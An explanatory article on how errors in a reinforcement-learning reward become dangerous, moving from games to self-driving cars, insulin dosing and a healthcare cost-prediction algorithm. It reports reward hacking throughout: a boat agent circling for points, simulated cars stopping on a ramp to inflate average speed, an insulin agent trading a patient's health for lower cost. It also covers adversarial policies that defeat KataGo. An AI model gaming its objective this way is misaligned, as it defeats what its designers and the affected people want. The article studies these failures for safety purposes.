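# From game-playing agents to cars and medical devices: how errors in an AI system's objective become dangerous, and how safety is established before release

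## Learning from a score, in games and outside them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and adjusts to earn higher scores. Researchers developed much of the method on games, from Atari video games to Go. It is now used in software that drives cars, and medical researchers have tried it for setting insulin doses and choosing treatments in intensive care. Agents often reach a high score in ways their designers did not want. This is harmless in a game, but the same kind of error in a car or an insulin pump can injure people. Researchers and engineers disagree about what a developer has to show before releasing such a system.

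### Observation, action, reward

The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The action changes the state, and the loop starts over. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The *reward function*, written R(s, a), gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … as large as possible, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An agent may need to repeat this loop millions of times, so it usually practises in a *simulator*, a program that computes which state follows from each action.

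An agent's total reward is calculated without reference to what its designers intended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this gap using small test worlds, grids of at most ten by ten cells, each with two functions. The agent trains on a reward function, R. A second function, R*, which the agent never observes, scores what the designers actually want. In one grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step, and the shorter path pushes a box into a spot where it can't be pushed back. R ignores the box, but R* subtracts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. Across the grids of this type, two standard learning algorithms of the time scored well on R and badly on R*.

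Leike and colleagues concede that the test looks unfair to the agent. They answer that safety-critical settings are likely to have the same structure, and that designers outside a toy world have no access to R* either. Developers therefore train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what people want.

### The CoastRunners boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a proxy reward going wrong, in which the company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced closely enough for a benchmark.

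The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing each pass to hit the targets as they reappeared. In the process it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

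In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected around 60 such cases, attribute the boat's behaviour to faulty reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster. It can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that every state has a fixed value and the agent is rewarded only for the change in value from one state to the next. Leaving discounting aside, a boat rewarded this way would gain nothing overall by returning to where it started. The targets broke this condition by giving reward again on every lap. Circling became the best policy for the reward as written, so the learning algorithm had worked. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

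OpenAI suggested several remedies: copying human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. In the same post, it noted that the last could fail, because an agent that had learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same small penalty in a setting where the stakes are much higher.

### Strong Go programs that lose to bad players

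Go programs fail in a different way, despite a reward that is hard to fault. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy play against each other and learn from the games. It is rewarded for winning, which is what everybody wants from it. KataGo also searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

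Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, by steering it into a position where it passed too early and lost on points. After a hand-written rule stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all of 1,000 games. The researchers then trained an attacker against the patched version, and it found a stranger attack. It forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them, then encircles the surrounding ring and captures it. This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, where a single move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware.

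The attacker plays poor Go and loses to amateurs. In a typical loss to the attacker, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and it often revised the estimate only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in more than 90 percent of games, once after giving the bot nine free stones. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. People in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a success, according to a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

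KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring was already forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of that defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

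| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Defender gives away two stones, no ring | 91% | 512 |
| Same version | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
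| Same defender | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped against existing attacks. The success rate of the separately trained attacker in the fifth row fell from 81 percent to 4 percent once the defender searched 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack could be stopped with little computing power. New attacks remained a problem, because training that same attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender.

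In a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer guessed why so strong a program misses something that a novice can learn to see. Such rings may be so rare that a simple, wrong rule for judging whether a group is safe works in more than 99.9 percent of cases. The developer gave a probability of a little over 70 percent that the cause was rare data combined with the convolutional network. The transformer's defeat is evidence against blaming the convolutional network. Rare data is still a plausible cause, since two equal copies of one policy seldom lead each other into positions that neither handles well.

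In traffic as in games, high average skill, even far above human level, does not guarantee a minimum level of performance in rare situations. The win rates themselves do not carry over to traffic, because hardly anyone on a road has trained for months to defeat one particular car. Only evidence about cars can show how often a car meets its own equivalent of the ring.

### What a game supplies

Both stories depend on conditions that hold in games but mostly don't hold on streets or in hospitals: the score is the goal, the simulator is exact, the system can restart without consequences, and there are no bystanders.

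The only goal in Go is to win, so a programmer can write it in one line. Even some games are harder to score, and in CoastRunners a player can score highly without finishing the race. A driver has to arrive, obey the law, brake gently and hit nobody, and no instrument measures how well they do all of these together. In medicine, the outcome that matters may come weeks or years after the dose. Researchers therefore reward the system for something they can measure sooner, such as the time a patient's blood glucose spends within a target range.

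KataGo also trains under exactly the rules it later plays by. Engineers who simulate traffic have to model tyres, rain on a sensor and, hardest of all, how other people react. To simulate a diabetic patient, they have to model meals, exercise and a metabolism that differs from person to person. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. A policy that learns to exploit a bug in a game can keep exploiting it when it plays, but a policy trained in a simulator is then used in a world without the bug. *Misspecification* therefore covers a wrong simulator as well as a wrong reward. The term means a gap between what developers told a system to do, or told it about the world, and what they and the public want from it.

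Mistakes made during learning also matter more outside games. The grids of Leike and colleagues reset after at most 100 steps. The Go attacker began with random moves and lost nearly every game at first, but those losses only used some electricity. Trial and error on a public road would cause crashes, and nobody can undo an overdose of insulin. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "safe exploration", the avoidance of harm while an agent is still learning, as one of five research problems.

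The CoastRunners agent rammed boats in a video game, so its collisions hurt nobody. An AI system that drives a car can injure pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part in an experiment. In a hospital, the patient is both the environment the policy acts on and the person a bad action hurts. Experiments with reward errors in simulated traffic and glucose control give some idea of what the harm could look like.

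### How engineers build the real systems

The older standard design for a robotaxi divides the work among separate programs. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, prediction software estimates where each will go, and planning software picks a path, largely by rules and scoring formulas that engineers write by hand. Nobody makes a robotaxi by putting a game-playing agent on a road and having it learn from a score.

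Developers can add a learned part without a reward by recording human drivers and training a policy to imitate them. Imitation works less well in near-crashes, because good drivers seldom get into them and the recordings contain few examples to copy. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards, using more than 100,000 miles of city driving to train a policy. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, but the combination cut failures in the hardest ones by over 38 percent. These were test scenarios, so the figure by itself is weak evidence about crashes on the road. Other groups use no human recordings and train driving policies by self-play among simulated cars.

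The division into modules has since blurred. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company, now runs its commercial cars on a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, trained end to end from sensor input to driving decisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the same model underlies a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates it. The Critic checks everything from legal compliance to the feel of the brakes. Waymo (2026) warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Because self-play left KataGo with blind spots, it is reasonable to question whether a Critic that shares its foundation with the Driver is independent enough.

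Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment takes more than better AI, and that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks. Waymo also uses end-to-end training, but this need not conflict with his warning, since a company can train a network as one piece without relying on it unchecked. Thirumalai also had a commercial interest in making this argument, because Waymo's newer rivals rely on single end-to-end systems.

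Medical researchers have no equivalent of a test fleet, but in intensive care an algorithm can learn a policy from records of what clinicians observed, what treatment they gave and how the patient fared. These records don't show what would have happened at a dose that no clinician gave. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to address this by using statistics to estimate how a new policy would perform from records of other people's decisions. Commercial insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically mostly run control formulas designed by engineers, and reinforcement learning for insulin is still largely limited to simulated patients.

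### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided AI safety into three kinds of problem, and the division has remained in use. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt, it might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. This is a problem of *specification*, because the objective differs from what the designers intended. If the robot breaks a vase, an object it never encountered in training, the problem is one of *robustness*. *Assurance* concerns whether people can understand the machine and keep control of it, for instance by switching it off.

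CoastRunners is a specification failure, and KataGo's ring is a robustness failure. Leike and colleagues had already formalized this distinction. A problem is one of specification if the agent's reward, R, differs from the intended objective, R*, and one of robustness if the two are identical and the agent still does badly. Correcting the reward would therefore have fixed the boat's behavior but not KataGo's weakness.

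Of the three terms, assurance has changed meaning the most. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) defines it as the ability to verify that a system works as intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as expected, including specification, design and verification. The broad sense suits cars and medical devices better, because regulators have to decide whether a system is safe enough for a stated use, and assurance in this sense is the work of justifying confidence that it is.

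Long use alone can be poor evidence that a system is safe. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited the flaw before they looked for it. Engineers of aircraft and conventional car parts can often use control theory, the mathematics of keeping a physical system within bounds, to guarantee a very low chance of failure. Machine learning had no comparable guarantees when CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed the field in 2021.

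## When an error in the objective is harmless and when it injures people

Outside games, developers almost always train agents on a reward that is wrong somewhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this close to unavoidable for complex tasks. Many of these errors never hurt anyone. A *benign misspecification* is one whose worst realistic result injures nobody. A *safety-critical misspecification* can lead to injury or death in the conditions where people use the system. The definition includes those conditions because the same reward can be benign in one place and safety-critical in another. For example, the CoastRunners reward was harmless in a video game but could injure people if it were used to train an agent to steer a real ferry.

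### What counts as unsafe

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies a definition of safety from engineering to learned systems. By this definition, making a system safe means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harm.

An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity, calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity and adding the results. When engineers don't know the probabilities because the facts are hard to gather, they face *epistemic uncertainty*. A carmaker that knows a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours can use that rate to calculate risk, but it faces epistemic uncertainty about sandstorms if nobody has ever run the sensor in one.

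Ordinary training minimises only risk, estimated as the average loss over m examples, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how far the output of model h for xᵢ is from the right answer yᵢ. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several things that this average leaves out. The examples may come from different conditions than those in which the model will be used. Rare situations may have no examples, so the model's behaviour there depends on its built-in assumptions. A model with an excellent long-run average can still do badly on the few cases it is used for, which matters a great deal if those cases are patients. L also usually doesn't account for injury. Reinforcement learning has similar gaps because it also optimises an expected total.

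For some applications, good average performance is enough. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) puts medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing in "Type A", where a wrong output can change a person's life. "Type B" includes setting video compression, choosing the top story on a news page and identifying speech sounds in a recording. Varshney noticed that people tend to know least about how often errors happen in the applications where errors do the most harm, although there is no reason in principle why this should be so. A news site can try two versions of a page on millions of readers and keep the better one. A hospital sees far fewer patients, can't experiment on them freely, and often doesn't know whether the next patient will resemble those in its records. Games belong with Type B because their errors do little harm and there is less uncertainty about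 how often they happen.

The threshold for harm is partly a social choice. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. They also exclude consequences that are delayed and hypothetical, such as a worse life that might follow from seeing an advertisement for a lower-paid job. That exclusion is reasonable for advertisements but harder to defend in medicine, where a lot of harm develops slowly.

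### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

Many later studies of reward errors build on an experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Like Leike and colleagues in their gridworlds, Pan and colleagues trained agents on one reward and scored them on another, but they deliberately put an error in each training reward.

In the traffic task, the first of four, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day in a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the insulin task, it chooses a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

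Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A proxy has the wrong *weights* if it includes the right things in the wrong proportions. It has the wrong *concept* (they say "ontological") if it measures something different from the goal, such as average speed instead of travel time. It has the wrong *scope* if it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitored speeds only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

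The researchers made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Task | Error in the proxy reward | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
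| Traffic | Average speed replaces travel time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weight on health too small | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

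The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Wrong weights lowered it in one case of four, wrong concepts in three of four, and wrong scope in the only case tested. Nine errors that researchers picked by hand are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern makes sense, because even a penalty that is too small deters an agent somewhat, while a missing one doesn't deter it at all. In the pandemic task, the missing term, political cost, was large. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which uses a version of the same task, gives political cost a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections.

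In the best-known result, an agent controlled cars on a ramp that had to join a highway. The true reward was short travel times, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there, which can produce a higher average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars are doing 25 metres per second on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges and everyone slows to 23, the average speed is 23. If it stops for good, the average is 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8, even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

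A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. Each of the simple detectors did poorly on at least one task, where it gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

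Checking beforehand that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated would not have helped much either. They were in most of the tasks, even for trained agents that exploited the gap between them. The one exception was average speed on the merging task, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation there, because they measured it on cars driving the way people normally drive, while Pan and colleagues had measured it on learning agents. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a reasonable proxy R as one that correlates with the true reward R* over the states and actions of some ordinary "base" policy, such as human driving. Reward hacking has occurred if training on R produces a policy π with J(π, R*) < J(π_base, R*), where J is the expected discounted reward that a policy collects. The definition doesn't limit how wrong R may be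 in states that the base policy seldom reaches, because they found that the gap there could be arbitrarily large in realistic cases.

In Riverraid, the proxy and the true goal mostly required the same skill. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so the true reward rose even though they shot less. The other proxy looks less safe. Enlarging the network did not reduce the true reward, but training for longer did, after a period in which both rewards had improved.

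Some of the Riverraid agents also found a bug that halts the plane at the start of a level while the game runs on. They survived without firing a shot and collected a high reward. This closely resembles the behavior of the merging car, which also scores well by standing still. In a game this wastes some computer time, but a car that stands still on a real ramp strands its passengers and could cause a rear-end collision.

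However, the experiment did not measure collisions of that sort. The five drops in true reward came from things like lost travel time, political cost and money, and none was a count of injuries. Pan and colleagues gave good evidence that more capable agents exploit errors that less capable ones miss, but their results don't show how often the exploitation would hurt someone.

### The same patient with the error reversed

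Whether an error endangers a patient can depend on its direction. Pan and colleagues rewarded their insulin agent for lowering a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and left out cost. They then made the expected cost of treatment the true reward, taking the point of view of a patient with little money. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones did, but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall.

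The error leaves the simulated patient poorer but in less danger, so it is harmless as long as the patient can pay. A patient who skipped doses because of the bill could still be harmed.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the same simulator with the two rewards swapped. Their proxy rewarded low spending on insulin and hospital visits, and their true reward was a standard measure of health risk. An agent trained on this proxy kept costs down at the expense of the patient's health. If a patient dies in the simulator, every remaining reward in the 20-day episode is zero. A reward that only subtracts costs is never above zero, so a dead patient scores better than a living one unless the designer adds a penalty for death. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also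 uses cost as the proxy and health as the true reward, so at least two later groups have studied this more dangerous version of the problem.

Both versions involve the same confusion between two quantities, and both count as a wrong concept. Classifying an error as one of the three kinds therefore helps a developer predict whether an agent will exploit a reward, but not whether anyone will get hurt. To predict injury, the developer has to ask whether the missing part of the objective was the part that protected the patient.

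### Errors that barely affect training

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examined whether errors in a language model's reward matter much when they affect only outputs the model rarely produces. They studied *policy gradient* training, the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models. Roughly, it makes an output more likely if it scores above the model's current average and less likely if it scores below.

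Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by how they change the growth of the true reward during training:

- Harmful errors give a bad output a high score, so that the model learns to produce it. A middling score can also do harm, by holding the model up at a bad output that it already favours.
- Benign errors make almost no difference. If an output gets a wrong score that is still below the model's starting average, it generally won't gain probability anyway.
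- Beneficial errors speed training up. Suppose a mediocre output is much likelier at the start than the best one. A correct, middling reward can then keep the model stuck on the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that wrongly marks it as worthless sends the model straight towards the best output.

They saw something like the beneficial case in practice when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints in the same answer. When the model earned half marks for each constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when only a fully correct answer earned marks.

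One exception to the rule about low scores is that scoring the best output too low can do harm. This matters for insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their cost-based proxy penalises the treatments that are best for the patient's health, because those treatments are expensive.

The second benign error that Shang and colleagues describe is a wrong reward for an improbable output. A model computes each output's probability from an internal score. In the simplest case, training changes the score of an output y at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − V), where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. If an output has a probability of one in a million and a reward 1 above the average, its score grows at a rate of 0.000001. The score of an output with a probability of 10 percent and a reward only 0.1 above the average grows at 0.01, 10,000 times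 as fast. Rare outputs therefore tend to stay rare for a long time, almost regardless of their reward.

The proof's guarantee covers only a limited training time. Suppose two models start out identical and train for a time T, one on the true reward and the other on a proxy that differs from it only on a set of outputs Z, and by no more than Δ. The probabilities they give to any event will differ by at most ε if the starting probability of Z is no more than 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)), where B is the largest size of the feature vectors that describe the outputs. With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires a starting probability below about one in a million for T = 1, and below one in 24 billion for T = 2. This is a worst-case bound, and real training may tolerate much higher starting probabilities. But because the required probability falls exponentially with training time, the theorem can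 be true even though the agents of Laidlaw and colleagues end up in states that their base policy rarely visited.

The result also concerns a simplified language-model setting, in which the model gives one complete answer to a prompt and receives one reward. A car takes many actions in a row, and each changes what it meets next, so a series of small, likely steps can lead to a situation that was very improbable at the start. Shang and colleagues leave such sequences to future work. Their tests on real language models partially supported the theory. A measure of reward quality that did not penalize errors on low-scoring outputs usually predicted training results better than the standard measure, though the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help.

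Even where the theorem applies, an error that is benign for training can be dangerous in use. The theorem shows that a model trained on the wrong reward ends up like one trained on the right reward, but both may be unsafe. If a driving policy starts with a one-in-a-million chance of accelerating towards a stopped truck, training on the correct reward reduces that chance only very weakly, just as training on a wrong reward would increase it only very weakly. Either policy may still accelerate towards the truck after training.

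### One trip in a million

Suppose an agent has a fault that ruins one attempt in a million. In a game, the fault lowers the average score by 0.0001 percent, and a developer who watches 10,000 test games has a 1 percent chance of seeing it. In a robotaxi fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week, the same fault occurs about once every two weeks. If each occurrence is a collision at speed, the fleet has a serious safety problem that doesn't show up in its average performance.

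A designer can try to give the fault more weight by attaching a large penalty to it. If an ordinary trip earns 1 point and a crash loses 1,000, one crash in a million trips lowers the average by about 0.001 points, which could easily disappear in the variation between training runs. The penalty would have to be about a million points to equal the reward from all the ordinary trips. Researchers have devised ways to check whether a driving reward makes such trade-offs sensibly. A larger penalty doesn't help with situations that never come up in training.

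The example also favors the developer by assuming that the fault's rate is known. A fault that nobody has seen has no measured rate, so it is more a case of uncertainty than of risk, as Varshney and Alemzadeh use the terms. Assuming that failures are regularly spaced is optimistic too, because all the cars in a fleet may run the same policy. If the fault depends on something like a flooded street, many of them could fail on the same afternoon.

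### Medical cost in place of medical need

A proxy error can also harm people for years without a visible accident. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year.

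The program made predictions and did not learn by trial and error, but its developers, like reward designers, needed a number to train it on. Medical need has no single measure, but insurance records contain exact costs, and sicker patients cost more on average. The developers therefore trained the program to predict each patient's costs for the coming year, and health systems read the result as a prediction of need. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the objective used the wrong concept, cost instead of need.

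Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year because they received less care. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to White patients', even when it predicted costs accurately. The developers had excluded race from the program's inputs, but this didn't help because the error was in what the program was predicting. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose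 from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Anyone who checked the program against its training target would have concluded that it worked well, because Black and White patients at the median score went on to cost nearly the same amount ($5,147 and $4,995). Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they had the predictions, the training target and the health records, and outside researchers rarely get all three.

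The program referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who were supposed to use their judgement in considering them for enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors thus corrected only a small part of the error, which is a poor sign for any plan that relies on a person at the end of the process to catch a bad objective.

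Changing the target worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7 percent under the second. However, the second model's highest-risk group accounted for a smaller share of all costs, 12.1 percent instead of 16.5. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, suggests that finding such an error need not take much data. It tested a method that compares possible targets and could identify the least biased one from 1,024 patient records, 3 percent of those available. The method only helps if someone has recorded a better target and thinks to compare it with the others.

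The study did not count how many patients got worse because they missed out, but there are reasons to think that some did. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that the schemes have limited capacity, so a healthier patient who gets in can take the place of a sicker one. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, by an amount that Obermeyer and colleagues link to a 30 percent difference in mortality. A definition of safety that covers only immediate harm might not cover this case. But untreated diabetes and high blood pressure kill people, so the error was safety-critical even though it could not have been identified from any single death.

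### Five questions about an error

A reader can ask five questions about a system with a flawed objective. Who is exposed, and does that include bystanders who never agreed to the risk? How severe is the worst realistic result? How often will it happen across all uses of the system, rather than per trip or per dose? Can anyone reverse it? Would anyone notice it using a measure other than the proxy the system optimizes?

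Whether an error is benign or safety-critical depends on the answers about exposure and severity. The other three answers show how much damage the error can do before somebody stops it. Industrial safety standards use a related idea to rate severity. The examples below apply the questions to five errors, assuming that the merging car is on a real road and the insulin agent is treating a real patient.

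| Error | Who is exposed | Worst realistic result | How often | Reversible? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat circles for points | Nobody | A lost race | Nearly every race | Yes | Yes, by watching |
| Car refuses to merge | Passengers and drivers behind | Rear-end collision | Potentially at every busy ramp | The delay, but not an injury | Yes from travel times, no from average speed |
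| Insulin agent saves money | The patient | Death | Potentially at every dose | Only if someone acts in time | Yes from glucose readings, no from spending |
| Driving fault on one trip in a million | Passengers and bystanders | Death | About every two weeks at 500,000 rides a week | No | Probably only after a crash |
| Cost stands in for medical need | Sick patients who cost little | Early death from untreated illness | Every time the program ranks patients | Partly | No from cost data, yes from health records |

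An error that is harmless in testing can injure people after release, even if the software stays the same. If a company tests ten cars on an empty track, each with a driver ready to brake, a fault that occurs on one trip in a million will probably never appear, and the driver may catch it if it does. If the company then runs the same software in a large driverless fleet, the fault will occur far more often because the cars make many more trips. More people will be exposed to it, and there will be no driver to brake.

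## The view that the objective must be corrected first

Some researchers hold that a developer should correct the reward before improving anything else. A better learning algorithm only maximizes the flawed reward more effectively, as Pan and colleagues found when their larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. More driving data doesn't help either, because the mistake is in the reward, not in what the agent knows about traffic.

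In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues make this argument about self-driving cars. Four of the five worked for Bosch, which makes car parts. They propose eight checks that designers can apply to a reward regardless of the learning algorithm. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Question for the designer | Example |
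|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | A bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane |
| 2. Order of preference | Does it rank two trips as people would? | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | How many crashes does it allow per successful trip? | One crash for every arrival |
| 4. Loopholes | Does the trained agent do something bad that the reward pays for? | Driving in circles to collect progress points |
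| 5. Missing outcomes | Does it leave out something people care about? | No term for passengers' comfort |
| 6. Double counting | Do two terms measure the same thing? | A crash penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward by watching the agent it trained? | Raising a weight until the car stops swerving |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the published account leave out part of the problem? | No mention of what ends a trip |

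### What driving researchers had rewarded

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its problem, so Knox's team wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards contained hints about how to drive, such as steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. A penalty for using fuel also discourages accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues argue that people do want to save fuel, so with the right weight the saving would never outweigh a collision. By contrast, nobody wants a car to steer straight for its own sake, so an agent can collect that reward while driving worse overall. Reward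 shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged would avoid the problem, but none of the eight closely studied papers with hints discussed such a guarantee.

The second check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, which anyone would prefer. The totals could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and took away 0.00002 points for a completely wrecked car. On a 1 km route, the halfway crash earned about 501 points and the parked car 0.

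One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashing matters less. The others were for simulated traffic, and nobody was about to release those agents on a street. The review is therefore evidence about research habits before 2021, not about commercial robotaxis.

### How many crashes a reward allows

The two remaining rewards put the parked car first, but that doesn't show that they penalised crashes enough. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and let p be the share of trips that arrive, while the rest crash halfway. At the indifference point,

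G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(parked)).

The crashed trip adds half a trip's distance, so the distance per crash is (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of a trip.

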